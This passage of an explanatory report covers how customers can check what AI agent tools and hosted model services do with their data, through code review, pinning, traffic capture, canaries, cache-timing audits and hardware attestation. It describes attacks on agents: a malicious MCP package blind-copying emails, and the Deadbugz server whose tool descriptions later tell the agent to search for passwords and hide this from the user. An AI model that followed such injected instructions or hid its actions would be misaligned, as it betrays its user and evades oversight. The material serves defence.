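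An agent using the package had no way to notice the extra copy. After each email, the tool returned a success message with the recipient and subject but not the BCC address. Version 1.0.18 also reported its version to hosts as 1.0.0. Somebody watching which servers the user's computer contacted would have seen nothing odd either, because the code sent a normal request to Postmark's real service, which then delivered the extra copy. The developer's address was, however, plainly visible in the source code.

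Koi's monitoring software flagged the change. Koi contacted the developer, who didn't reply but had deleted the package from npm by 25 September. Copies that people had already installed kept sending emails to the developer until their users removed them.

The theft is well established. Snyk's copy of the code contains the line, and OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, also lists the package as malicious from version 1.0.16. The number of emails the developer received is much less certain. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that 20% were in active use, and treated these as 300 organisations each sending 10 to 50 emails a day. The result was 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day, which Koi presents as a guess. The Hacker News puts total downloads at 1,643. This total includes the clean versions, and one organisation can download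 a package many times, so there may have been far fewer than 300 victims. Koi also warns of tools that users come to trust over months before the tools turn malicious, but here the clean versions covered only about two days.

### Pinning a version and reading each update

A customer who had inspected version 1.0.15 and told the host to run only that version would never have received the extra line. This is called version pinning. The customer records the exact version number and preferably also a hash, a short fingerprint of the file that changes if anyone alters its contents, and the host refuses to run anything else. When an update comes out, the customer compares it with the approved version before switching. This takes much less work than the first inspection because the customer reads only the changes, which in postmark-mcp would have included an unfamiliar email address.

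Many people don't pin their tools to a fixed version. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined configuration files for coding agents in public GitHub repositories. Of the 1,063 setups that used MCP, 24.5% had at least one unpinned MCP package. Typically, the configuration contained a command that fetches a package by name when the agent starts, so the same file could run different code next month. A pinned package usually relies on other packages, so the customer also needs a lockfile, which records their exact versions.

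The reviewer has to read the package that will run. Anyone who checked postmark-mcp by reading the GitHub repository of the same name would have read Postmark's clean code. A package and its repository can differ even when the developer is honest. According to *No Snake Oil* (2026), which examines Python packages, a repository's release label does not always point to the code the developer used to build the package.

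Some security tools pin a tool's definition, which the server sends to the model, instead of its code. They store a hash of all or part of the definition and warn the user if it changes. *SchemaCaps* (2026) reports that one scanner, mcp-scan 0.4.2, hashed only the description, so it gave no warning when a test server began to accept new inputs. Hashing the whole definition catches such changes, but in the same study's data it led to 2,004 requests for re-approval, of which 807 concerned only changes to titles or descriptions. Neither kind of hash would have stopped postmark-mcp, because the theft needed no change to the definition.

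Pinning delays security fixes until someone approves them. It also doesn't stop a package from downloading more code while it runs. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes a server that loads its main functions from an outside site, where an attacker replaces them after the customer has approved the server. A reviewer who finds that a package downloads code this way should treat that code as unread.

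If a model reviews the updates, a malicious developer can try to mislead it with instructions hidden in the code. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) had models look for paid advertising in MCP packages and told them to read each package only as text and ignore any instructions in it. Such a warning helps, but a reviewer shouldn't rely on it alone for a package from an unknown developer.

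### Servers whose code stays out of reach

All of this requires having the code that will run. The customer has that code for a local MCP server, which the host starts on its own machine. A remote server runs on the operator's machines, and the host reaches it over the internet. The operator can change the server's code between calls, and the customer has no file to pin. Some operators publish their source code, but the customer cannot tell whether the server is running that code without the kind of hardware proof that remote attestation provides.

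Most servers appear to be available only remotely. In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues counted 332,130 remote-only servers (66%), 151,497 available only as local packages, and 21,129 available in both forms. One of these figures is probably wrong, because the paper also gives 332,130 as the total number of remote endpoints, which should include the servers available in both forms. If 332,130 is the total, 311,001 servers are remote-only, which is still 64% of all servers.

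Some entries in this census are not working servers. Of the remote endpoints, 101,363 accepted the researchers' connection and another 159,724 required credentials. Among the local packages, 52,051 names had no published release, which left 122,656 packages that the researchers could read. By these counts, remote servers still outnumber readable packages by about two to one. Because the census counts servers rather than calls, it doesn't show how much of agents' work goes through code that outsiders can't inspect.

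In the official MCP registry, which is much smaller, local packages are instead more common than remote endpoints. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) analysed all 21,643 servers listed there in August 2026. Local packages appeared in 73.1% of the version records and remote endpoints in 35.9%, though servers with many versions count more heavily in these percentages. Kraishan could fetch source code for 66.3% of the servers. Another 2,548 servers pointed to repositories that no longer existed.

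Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version in the registry, 370 had moved their remote endpoint to a different host while keeping their name. Some may simply have changed hosting companies. But existing users get no notice of such a move through MCP, so an agent could start sending documents to a machine that nobody at the firm had approved.

Local tools can also depend on remote code. The PDF converter that Shi and colleagues found runs on the user's machine. Its code shows that it sends the file to an external service, but not what that service does with it. Pouryousef and colleagues had the same problem when they studied advertising. They concluded that operators had placed the ads in 49 local packages, but in 22 of these the paid links came from the operator's own remote system. For those 22, the researchers had to rely mostly on the operators' own statements.

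## Testing a service from outside with marked data and traffic capture

A customer who can't read a remote server's code can send the server a fake contract and watch what happens to it. The test needs no cooperation from the operator and works on closed services and compiled programs as well as open code. It shows what the service does on the day of the test, including behavior the operator forgot or chose not to disclose.

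Privacy policies sometimes omit companies that receive users' data. In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 popular chatbots and recorded the browser's traffic. Seventeen of the chatbots shared information with at least one outside company. Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent readable text from the conversation, including the question and parts of the reply, to Microsoft Clarity, a service that records what visitors see on a page for the site's owner to replay. All three privacy policies name some of the outside companies that receive data, but not Clarity.

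The method can also support a company's claims. Seven of the chatbots offered a private mode, and the researchers saw no conversation text or user identity reach an outside company in those sessions.

### Setting up a trial run

Before trusting the converter with a real contract, the law firm could test it with an invented one that has a different canary in each of four places: the body text, a footnote, the file name and the PDF's hidden metadata. If a canary surfaces later, the firm can tell which part of the file the operator kept. *ContextLeak* (2025), which measures how much private data leaks from examples given to a model, uses random strings of characters, rare words, and false statements, such as that the sun rises in the west, as canaries. Random strings are easiest to search for because they almost never appear by chance, but a false statement might survive a paraphrase that drops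 a random string.

Text processing removes some canaries. In *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a study of how to trace agents to their owners, the best canaries almost always survived ordinary clean-up of web text. When a language model extracted the text instead, each of these still survived more than 60% of the time.

The firm should call the converter directly, without a model. In normal use, the host passes the converted text, including the canaries, to the model provider, so if a canary turns up later, either company could be the source.

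If the tool or its client runs locally, the tester puts it in a sandbox that holds only fake files and credentials. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) describes such a setup for MCP servers, with a logger that records every request a server makes to an outside service. The programming language matters less here than when reading code. The dynamic analyser in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) detected risky behaviour in all nine deliberately vulnerable servers it ran, regardless of their language.

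Getting real tools to run can be harder. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, tried to start 7,222 local open-source MCP servers automatically. They succeeded with 86.3% of the Python servers and 72.7% of those for Node, a JavaScript platform, but only 11.9% of the Rust servers. Testing a server that does start may still reveal nothing, because many tools need particular arguments, credentials or settings before they read any sensitive data (*MCP-SandboxScan*, 2026). The tester therefore has to supply convincing fakes.

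The next step is to capture the traffic. Programs encrypt nearly everything they send, so a plain recording shows only addresses and sizes. An intercepting proxy sits between the program and the internet, decrypts each message, logs it, and encrypts it again before passing it on. This works only if the program accepts the proxy's certificate in place of the real server's, and some programs refuse. Others may bypass the proxy by using QUIC, a newer way of carrying web traffic. *Network-Level Guardrails against Supply-Chain Vulnerabilities in Agentic Systems* (2026) blocked QUIC during its tests for this reason, and also recorded the raw network packets.

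Reading the captured messages can reveal problems that a list of servers contacted would not show. The malicious postmark-mcp package contacted only Postmark's real service, but a proxy would have shown an unfamiliar blind-copy address in every email request.

Programs often compress or encode data before sending it, so a simple text search of the captured traffic isn't enough. Jazlan and colleagues decompressed and decoded the traffic, then searched for each item in dozens of forms, including cryptographic hashes. This is how they found chatbots sending hashed email addresses, which an advertiser can match with the same hashes from other sites.

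To catch side effects, the tester records the files in the sandbox and the contents of any connected accounts before and after the calls, then compares the two records. For the converter's account, that would include stored documents, sharing permissions and active links. Some effects appear only after several calls. Huang and colleagues planted fake credentials outside the folder that each tool was meant to use, then checked whether a call could retrieve them. In Anthropic's Git server, one tool accepted a file from outside the project folder and a second tool then returned its contents, which testing either tool alone would have missed.

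The researchers repeated each attack with and without a sandbox, resetting the files in between, and checked that ordinary requests still worked in the sandbox. They confirmed 150 vulnerable cases. They left out hosted services because they couldn't reproduce them on their own machines. For a hosted converter, a tester can compare only the files and accounts on the customer's side.

Finally, the tester compares the number of bytes sent with the number the task needed. A service that converts a 2 MB contract has to receive the file, but a 200 MB upload would need an explanation. This check works even if the program rejects the proxy's certificate, because encryption does little to hide the size of an upload.

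### What Grok Build uploaded

In July 2026, a researcher using the name cereblab applied much of this method to Grok Build, a coding agent from Elon Musk's AI company xAI (now also called SpaceXAI). Grok Build runs on a developer's computer and sends requests to a model in the cloud. *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* (cereblab, 2026) describes tests of version 0.2.93 with an ordinary consumer account.

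The researcher created a throwaway Git repository, a project folder with a recorded history of changes, and put a unique marker in each file. One file held a fake API key and a fake database password. Grok Build accepted the proxy's certificate, so the researcher could read the captured messages. When the agent read the file with the fake credentials, the client sent the file's contents to the model without redacting them. It also packed them into an archive and uploaded it to a separate storage address. Any cloud-based coding agent has to send the model the files it works on, but that doesn't require uploading a second copy to storage.

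In a control run, cereblab told the agent to reply "OK" and not to read any files. The marker from an unopened file didn't appear in the traffic to the model. Someone who checked only that traffic could have concluded that unread files stayed on the developer's computer.

cereblab ran Grok Build on a 12 GB repository of random files, which the client couldn't compress. The client sent 192 KB to the model and 5.10 GiB to storage, about 27,800 times as much. The storage server accepted every upload, including 73 chunks of about 75 MB each, and the client was still uploading when the researcher stopped recording. Uploads continued even after requests to the model began failing because the account had reached its free limit.

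The byte count showed that far more data was leaving the computer than the model received, but it did not show which files were being sent. To find out, cereblab planted a canary file in a real project and again told the agent to reply "OK" without opening anything. The proxy captured a 152 KB upload containing a Git bundle, a single file that holds a whole repository. The researcher unpacked it and found the canary word for word, along with the project's other tracked files and its full history. A second, unrelated project gave the same result. The Hacker News (2026) points out that a project's history can include passwords that a developer deleted from the current files long ago.

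During the canary test, cereblab had turned off a setting called "Improve the model", which controlled whether xAI could train on the data. The client still uploaded the data, and xAI's server still sent the client a configuration with uploads enabled.

Coding agents can work without sending a repository bundle. In cereblab's comparison, reported by The Hacker News, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex sent none. Google's Gemini sent none while idle, but a usage limit cut short its test on a realistic task.

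### The first conclusion was wrong

cereblab had at first concluded that the large uploads failed and that the client then deleted them locally. The evidence was a network monitor that showed less than 1 MB leaving Grok Build. But the monitor was watching one process, and a separate process handled the uploads. Some of the data also went straight to Google's servers, so a monitor limited to xAI's address would have missed it too. The safer place to measure is the edge of the sandbox, where all outgoing traffic has to pass.

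The researcher also stopped using the client's upload queue as evidence. An earlier draft had treated an emptying queue as a sign of successful uploads, but the queue also empties when the client stops trying to upload the files and discards them.

Another user, wetlink, replied on cereblab's page with a similar correction. wetlink had reported that Grok Build ignored two configuration-file settings for turning off uploads, but environment variables on wetlink's computer had been overriding them. wetlink's other evidence supported the main finding. Logs on a second computer showed 339 queued uploads from four repositories, and in one session the "repository" was the user's entire home directory.

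cereblab lists what the tests did not prove. They did not show that xAI trained on the uploaded code. The researcher did not test files that Git had been told to ignore, kept the log for only the largest of four repository sizes, and did not search all of xAI's documentation for a description of the uploads.

The tests give strong evidence, but not direct proof, that xAI stored the data. The server accepted the uploads, and both the program and a file prepared for upload contained the name of a Google Cloud storage bucket. The tests could not show how long the files stayed there. xAI confirmed that it had kept data in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, acknowledging that retention had been on by default during the early beta, except for customers with ZDR. The company also maintained that it had respected users' choice to disable uploads. That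 may refer to a different setting, since turning off "Improve the model" did not stop the uploads.

### The switch-off and the promised deletion

On 13 July, version 0.2.93 stopped uploading repositories. The Hacker News reports that cereblab ran it six more times and saw no storage uploads. The researcher hadn't updated the program, but xAI's server was now sending it a configuration that disabled the uploads.

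The six clean runs were good evidence that the uploads had stopped, but xAI could have turned them back on without issuing an update, because version 0.2.99 still contained the upload code. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*, the engineer Wes Eklund also traced the change to a remote switch and found the code in later versions. xAI then published Grok Build's source code, and Willison found that the function for uploading a session now just returns an error.

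Musk promised that all user data uploaded until then would be "completely and utterly deleted". Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* lists how customers could verify this as an open question. An outside test can't confirm the deletion, because if cereblab's canaries never surface, xAI may have deleted them or they may still be in a backup that nobody opens. Developers who used the tool therefore have good reason to replace any password or key it could have uploaded, even if they trust the promise.

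Grok Build also gained a `/privacy` command for turning off retention. When cereblab tested it, the command did not limit what the client sent, so users who run it still depend on xAI to discard the data it receives.

### Traffic beyond the first server

Traffic capture worked well on Grok Build because the program ran on the tester's own computer. With a hosted converter, the proxy records the contract sent to the operator and the text returned, but it can't record the operator passing a copy to another company.

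Testers sometimes find clues to this later traffic. LeakyLM, a study by researchers at IMDEA Networks Institute, examined the websites of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Perplexity. Claude's website loaded a configuration file into the browser that listed eleven advertising and analytics services. Anthropic's servers were set up to forward events to these services if the user had accepted non-essential cookies. The forwarding would happen between servers, so the browser could not record or block it. The researchers learned of it because the configuration happened to pass through the browser. They have no evidence that any of the trackers they studied read users' conversations.

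### Detecting a cache by its speed

Stored data can sometimes be detected from its effect on how a service behaves. When a model processes a prompt, it computes numerical representations of the text. Many providers cache these for a while so that the model can reuse them and start answering sooner when another prompt begins with the same text. A customer can therefore look for a cache by measuring response times.

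Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, turned this into a statistical test. Their null hypothesis is that the provider stores nothing about one user's prompt that affects how quickly it answers a later prompt from another user. To test it, they collected two sets of response times:

- For a cache miss, they sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, which almost certainly had no counterpart in the cache, and measured the time until the first piece of the answer arrived.
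- For a possible cache hit, one user first sent a random prompt, up to 25 times. Another user then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending, and the researchers timed the answer.

The test used two sets of 250 response times, one for each kind of request, collected in random order. Under the null hypothesis, both sets come from the same distribution. If the provider caches prompts, the second set should tend to be faster.

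To compare the sets, they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions. Let *F*_hit(*t*) be the share of possible hits answered within time *t*, and *F*_miss(*t*) the same share for misses. The test looks for the largest gap between the two:

*D* = max over *t* of [*F*_hit(*t*) − *F*_miss(*t*)]

With 250 timings in each set, the probability of a gap of at least *D* arising by chance is roughly e^(−250*D*²). Gu and colleagues required a probability below 10⁻⁸, which means a gap of about 0.27. For example, 70% of the possible hits might have arrived by a certain moment, but only 43% of the misses. They used a stricter threshold when they ran several tests on the same service. Such a strict threshold makes a false accusation very unlikely, but the test can miss a cache that saves little time or that later prompts rarely reach.

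The researchers first checked for caching within one user's account, then between users in the same organisation, then between unrelated customers. In September and October 2024 they found caching at 8 of 17 providers. At 7 of these, including OpenAI, unrelated customers shared a cache for at least one model, so one customer could in principle learn that someone else had recently sent a prompt with a particular beginning. A single test with 25 preparatory requests per sample cost between $1.69 and $8.44 on the chat models.

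For one OpenAI chat model and one Anthropic model, the test found a cache shared within an organisation but not between customers, as both companies documented. But the test missed DeepSeek's cache. The researchers knew they were getting cache hits because DeepSeek's replies included how much text had been read from the cache, yet response times did not differ significantly. The test also detects only stored data that affects speed, so a provider could log every prompt permanently and still pass.

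### Later cache audits

These results are now out of date. After Gu and colleagues told the providers what they had found, at least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations.

In November and December 2025, *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks with the same kind of timing test and the same threshold. None of the three shared a cache between accounts when Fahey called them directly, but all three did when the requests went through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. By default, OpenRouter uses its own account with each provider, so the provider can't tell the gateway's customers apart.

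Response times alone would have revealed the sharing only at Fireworks. For Groq and OpenAI, Fahey relied on the number of cached tokens (pieces of text) that the provider reported in its reply. Groq reported cached tokens in every test between two OpenRouter accounts, and OpenAI did in 4.8% of tests. The sharing disappeared when each customer supplied their own provider key.

Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, also used the reported counts, and needed only four requests per test. Alice and Bob have separate accounts with the same gateway. Alice sends a new random prompt, Bob sends the same prompt, Alice repeats it, and Bob sends an unrelated one. If *h* is the number of tokens read from the cache, the possible results include:

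| Alice, new prompt | Bob, same prompt | Alice, repeat | Bob, unrelated prompt | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *h* | *h* | 0 | Bob read a cache entry that Alice created |
| 0 | 0 | *h* | 0 | The cache worked, but Bob could not read Alice's entry |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Inconclusive, because the test never produced a cache hit |

Without Alice's repeat, the last two results would look the same, and a tester could mistake a failed test for good privacy. Sun and colleagues tested 24 of 28 popular models on OpenRouter in the summer of 2026, and 11 gave inconclusive results. They found sharing between accounts for 12 models, which handled 33.7% of the eligible traffic, and no sharing on the tested route for the remaining one.

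The possible harm has also grown. In 2024, Gu and colleagues tried to recover another user's prompt piece by piece and could not do it reliably. In a controlled test, Sun and colleagues recovered eight consecutive words they had sent from a second account. They chose each word from a known list of four, which made the task easier. Reading a stranger's contract would be much harder, but the test shows that the method can work on a live service.

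Timing tests may become less useful as providers defend against them. *Mirage* (2026) describes a defence that leaves sensitive text in the shared cache and disguises response times when it detects probing. This protects other customers from snooping, but an auditor who measures only response times could miss a cache that the provider still keeps.

### How many canaries a test needs

One canary was enough to show that Grok Build sent the file off the computer, because the proxy recorded everything that left. Finding out whether a hosted converter keeps a document is much harder, because the tester has to wait for the stored copy to cause something visible.

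Let *s* be the chance that one canary reveals retention during the test. If the canaries are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* does so is 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of a detection, the tester therefore needs

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *s*)

When *s* is 1%, this gives 298.1, so the tester needs 299 canaries.

| Chance that one canary reveals retention | Canaries for a 95% chance of a detection | Canaries for a 99% chance |
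|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0 | No number is enough | No number is enough |

The tester needs more canaries if some are lost in the service's processing. If only 60% survive, a 1% chance per canary falls to 0.6%, and the tester needs 498 canaries instead of 299.

The last row applies to copies that nobody ever uses, such as an unopened backup.

Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose the converter keeps every document, and canaries can surface only if thieves publish the whole database, which has a 1% chance of happening during the test. All 299 canaries would surface together or not at all, so the chance of detecting any would still be 1%. Putting 299 canaries in one contract has much the same problem. Spreading them over different days, accounts and file types helps with some kinds of retention, but not with a single database that holds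 everything.

Raising *s* usually makes more sense than sending thousands of documents. A tester can include a unique web link that records any visit, or a fake password that triggers an alarm when someone tries it. If the service answers questions from a search index, the tester can ask it about the canary from a second account. All of these methods depend on a person or program using the stored copy.

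### Services that behave well at first

A test also assumes that the service will treat later calls like those in the trial. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026), a report from the security company Pillar Security, describes an MCP server built to break that assumption. The server offered two harmless-looking tools, for formatting and summarising text, and behaved as described for the first three calls.

The server counted each client's calls separately and, after the third, changed the tool descriptions it sent to the model. The new descriptions contained instructions for the agent to look for passwords and keys on the user's computer and to hide this from the user. A reviewer who connected to the server, tried each tool once and read the descriptions would have found nothing wrong.

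The campaign doesn't seem to have got far. On 10 August 2026, one GitHub account opened 23 requests within 74 minutes to add the server to other people's projects or list it in directories. None of the projects had merged the change when Fogel checked. Fogel could confirm the trigger in the server's source code because the same account had published it. If the code had been private, testers would have had to find the trigger by trial and error.

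Making a fourth call and requesting the descriptions again would have exposed this server. But another server could behave normally for a thousand calls, until a particular date, or until it received a document that looked real. The attacker gains nothing during that time, but a tester can't know how long to keep testing.

The law firm can make this harder for an operator by continuing to test after it starts using the converter. It could mix a few fake contracts with the real ones, sent from the same account and in the same format, and keep recording the traffic and tool descriptions on its own side. A server that changes its behavior after a set number of calls would then do so while the firm was still recording, but it might already have received real contracts by then.

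## Asking for hardware proof of what code is running

An outside test can't distinguish a converter that secretly saves contracts from one that doesn't, but the two run different code. If the law firm knew what code a remote machine had loaded, it could choose the converter that saves nothing. Remote attestation provides this information. The machine's hardware measures the code and signs the measurement, and the caller checks the measurement and the signature before sending any data.

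Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which describes the company's 2024 system for running AI requests in the cloud, argues for this approach. Researchers generally can't verify a cloud service's promise not to log user data, and the provider often can't enforce the promise on its own staff. A new version of the software may log more than the old one, or an administrator may copy customer data while repairing a broken server. With attestation, the caller sends data only to a machine running a program the caller has already approved, so it doesn't have to trust the staff to follow a policy.

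Attestation could also reveal a change the operator is forced to make. If a court ordered the converter to keep documents, as happened to OpenAI in 2025, and the approved program had no way to save them, the operator would have to load a different program. The firm's next check would fail, and its host could stop sending contracts.

### How the hardware measures a program

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of a processor whose memory the hardware shields even from the machine's operator. One kind is the confidential virtual machine, in which the processor encrypts the memory of a whole virtual computer. The cloud company can start or stop this computer, but an administrator who copies its memory gets only encrypted data. AMD's version is called SEV-SNP, and Intel's is called TDX.

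These machines protect the main processor's memory but leave graphics processors (GPUs) exposed (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, 2025). A converter that reads scans with an AI model would therefore also need a GPU with its own protection, such as NVIDIA's H100 in confidential mode.

The measurement is a hash of the code. Many systems build it up with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip or a software equivalent. As the machine starts, it hashes each component before running it and adds the result to a register:

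*r*_new = H(*r*_old ‖ H(component))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. The final value depends on every component and the order the machine loaded them in, so adding one instruction to the converter for saving files would change the final value.

The TEE shields the program from the people who run the machine, but it does not stop the program itself from saving a contract or sending it elsewhere.

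### One exchange, step by step

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, has published a general architecture for remote attestation. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) summarises its roles. An attester, here the converter's machine, produces evidence about itself. A verifier compares the evidence with reference values, which are measurements of known-good software. A relying party then decides whether to go ahead. The law firm's host could act as both verifier and relying party, or the firm could pay an independent company to act as verifier.

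Bodea and colleagues built a platform for cloud agents called Omega, which checks a machine once before the user sends it anything. Applied to the converter, their exchange would go like this:

1. The host generates a fresh random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the converter.
2. The program inside the TEE generates a pair of encryption keys. The private key never leaves the TEE.
3. The processor creates a report containing the measurement of the loaded code (*m*), the nonce (*n*) and a hash of the public key (*k*). It signs all three, σ = Sign(*m*, *n*, H(*k*)), with a key that the chip maker has certified.
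4. The host checks the signature and the chip maker's certificate, and confirms that *n* is the number it has just sent.
5. The host compares *m* with the measurement of a published build that the firm has approved.
6. The host hashes the public key it received and compares the result with H(*k*). If everything matches, it uses the key to set up an encrypted connection and sends the contract.

Without the nonce, a dishonest operator could record a report while the machine was running the approved program, then replay it after loading another. If the report didn't include the key, the operator could get a genuine report from one machine and receive the contract on another.

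Bodea and colleagues analyzed their version with Tamarin, a program that searches for flaws in security protocols. They proved that after a successful check, the user and a genuine Omega machine share a key that an attacker on the network doesn't know. The proof assumes that the hardware's reports are correct.

Simple tampering is easy to catch. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested an attested program on Amazon's cloud against three kinds of simulated cheating. The checks caught a changed line of code in all 10 trials, an altered byte in the signed document in all 100 trials, and an altered response in all 100 trials. Sokolov got similar results with a software imitation of a TPM, which rejected a replayed report and exposed a swapped model. Sokolov's experiment shows that the protocol works, but it did not test the security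 of real chips.

### From "this code is running" to "nothing is kept"

A valid report shows the law firm which program will receive the contract, but the firm needs to know several other things before it can conclude that the program will keep nothing. In most of the failures below, the converter runs exactly the program that the firm approved, and the signature is genuine.

| What must hold | How the converter could fail | Would the host's check notice? |
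|---|---|---|
| Someone competent has reviewed the source code | The approved program contains a forgotten line that logs each contract's text | No |
| The build is reproducible | The operator built the published program from different source code | No, unless someone rebuilds it and compares |
| The measurement covers the settings | A setting loaded after startup turns on debug logging | No |
| The program has no persistent storage | It writes an encrypted copy to disk and keeps the key | No |
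| The program can send data only to the caller | It passes the scan to an outside text-recognition service | No |
| Logs and error reports reveal no content | A crash report carries page 12 to an error-tracking company | No |
| The contract stays encrypted until it is inside the TEE | A server in front of the TEE decrypts it first | Yes, if the host insists on the key in the report |
| The hardware is sound | Someone has extracted a chip's signing key and forges reports | No |

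Attestation can confirm that a remote server is running the code its operator published, but somebody still has to read that code. The reviewer also needs a reproducible build, which means that anyone who compiles the source gets an identical file, so that they can calculate the expected measurement themselves. Otherwise, the operator could publish clean source code alongside the measurement of a program that logs everything.

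The review has to cover the operating system inside the TEE and any libraries, as well as the conversion code. The operating system can write crash files, for example, and a library can send usage statistics to its developer. Each update changes the measurement, so the host will refuse the new version until the firm approves it, as if the firm had pinned the remote server's version.

Encrypted storage can be mistaken for no storage. Omega gives agents a long-term memory, which it encrypts and writes to ordinary disks, and keeps a tamper-evident log of their tool calls. The cloud company can't read either, but both remain after the request ends. An agent platform may need to keep this data, and Omega doesn't claim to delete it. But if the converter ran on such a platform, the firm would have to check whether contracts could enter the memory or the log.

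The encrypted connection has to end inside the TEE as well. Many web services put a load balancer in front of their servers, which decrypts incoming requests and routes them to different machines. Apple warns that an engineer who turns on logging there to find a fault could record thousands of requests. If the converter were set up this way, the load balancer's log could contain a readable copy of the contract even if the program inside the TEE behaved correctly.

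### What Proof-of-Guardrail does not prove

A valid proof can have little to do with retention. For example, a chatbot's developer may claim to run a guardrail, a program that screens messages for unsafe or false content, but users can't see whether it runs. In Proof-of-Guardrail, a system by Jin and colleagues, the developer puts the public guardrail inside a TEE and then loads the private agent into it. With each answer, the TEE can supply a signed document containing the measurement of the guardrail program and a hash of the user's message and the answer. The user can then confirm that this guardrail handled the exchange.

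The researchers assume that the developer can read both the message and the answer, for instance because the bot runs on the developer's social media account. They did not try to prevent this. A user could therefore receive a valid proof with every reply while the developer stored the whole conversation.

The proof also doesn't show that the guardrail works well. One guardrail that Jin and colleagues tested, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe content. Because the guardrail's code is public, a malicious developer can practise against it until harmful answers get through. The measurement also doesn't cover the developer's own agent, which might bypass the guardrail if it can run commands inside the TEE. Jin and colleagues therefore suggest letting developers load only text prompts, not executable code. They conclude that nobody should advertise the system as proof of safety.

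Their agent also called an outside model, GPT-5.1, over the internet. The public code shows which service receives the data, but users have to decide whether to trust that service. A converter could have the same weakness. Its report might prove that a well-known text-recognition program processed the contract, while the converter's upload page, running outside the TEE, kept the PDF. The firm therefore needs to ask which program the report measures and whether the contract is ever readable anywhere else.

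### Comparing designs for agents and tools

Several research systems call agents or tools "attested", but they give the caller different evidence. Omega, by Bodea and colleagues, comes closest to the exchange described above. It runs on AMD processors with SEV-SNP and NVIDIA H100 GPUs, and its reports can cover the platform, the model, the agent's code and each request. Users can also set rules for which tools an agent may call and with what arguments. These rules blocked every attack in five test scenarios, and checking a call took about 40 milliseconds.

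Omega's first check takes about 25 seconds, with 8.3 seconds to attest the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent. Most of this work can be cached, after which attesting a request's input and output adds about 0.2 seconds. A firm would notice the initial wait when converting one contract, but it hardly matters over a thousand. In normal use, Omega was on average 7% slower than ordinary virtual machines and 36% slower than containers, a lighter way of isolating programs. These figures exclude the time spent measuring code. The prototype also lacked two protections in the design, the measured startup sequence and the hardware barrier between agents. Bodea and colleagues estimate that the barrier would add very little time.

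*ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026) addresses servers that change after a host has connected to them. Hosts often gain access to remote MCP servers through OAuth, a permissions standard that determines whether a host may use the server but not which program will handle the next call. ACLE-MCP adds a "capability lease", a short-lived signed permit tied to a recent check of the server's program. The lease also limits the call to a particular tool, certain arguments and an approved list of other services. A gate in front of the tool checks the lease immediately before the tool runs.

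The gate's effectiveness depended heavily on the age of the check. When the gate accepted only checks from the previous 50 milliseconds, it blocked every simulated case in which the server's state changed between the check and the call. With a limit of 500 milliseconds it blocked 60%, and with 5 seconds it blocked none. The exact percentages reflect the timing of the simulated changes, but a host that checks a server only when it connects will miss later changes. Encrypting the contract to a key held inside the TEE would remove much of this risk, because a replacement machine would not have the key.

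With ACLE-MCP, 95% of normal calls finished within 15.34 milliseconds, up 25.7% from 12.20 without it. That figure excludes the time real attestation would take, because Ding and colleagues simulated the hardware evidence in their main tests. They used a software TPM in a separate test. Their design also depends on the provider to run the gate honestly, and it covers only outside services that the provider declares or that the gate can observe. The design would help a well-meaning converter whose server had been compromised or misconfigured, but a converter that wanted to keep contracts could bypass its own gate.

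*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) relies on signed documents instead of hardware evidence. Each server publishes a small signed document stating its identity and the sensitivity of the data it may handle, such as "confidential". The host checks the signature against a stored list of trusted keys and confirms that the signer had authority to grant that level. The host also refuses any tool that its operator hasn't approved for that server.

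Metere had a language model try to defeat these checks. The checks rejected all 27,025 distinct attempts to disguise a forbidden tool's name and all 14,378 distinct forged documents. This is expected, because the host accepts only exact names and the model had no trusted signing key. The document doesn't contain a measurement of the running code, and Metere leaves expiry and revocation of individual documents for future work. The day after a trusted company signed the converter's document, the converter's operator could add a line of code that saves every contract, and the host would still accept the converter.

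| Design | What the caller can check | Hardware in the tests | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega | Platform, model, agent and request | AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA H100 | 7% over virtual machines and 36% over containers, plus the initial checks |
| ACLE-MCP | That a recent check of the server's program allows this call | None in the main tests, a software TPM in one other | 25.7% on the slower calls, with simulated evidence |
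| Attested Tool-Server Admission | That a trusted signer has cleared the server | None | One signature check per call |
| Proof-of-Guardrail | That a public guardrail handled the exchange | AWS Nitro Enclaves | 25% to 38%, plus about 0.1 seconds for each signed document |

Software signatures can still stop a host from connecting to an impostor, or show that nobody has altered a log. But as Sokolov points out, the program that signs a log is also the one whose behaviour is in doubt. A customer who reads "attested" in a product description should find out whether a chip measured the running code or a company signed a statement about it.

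### Private Cloud Compute

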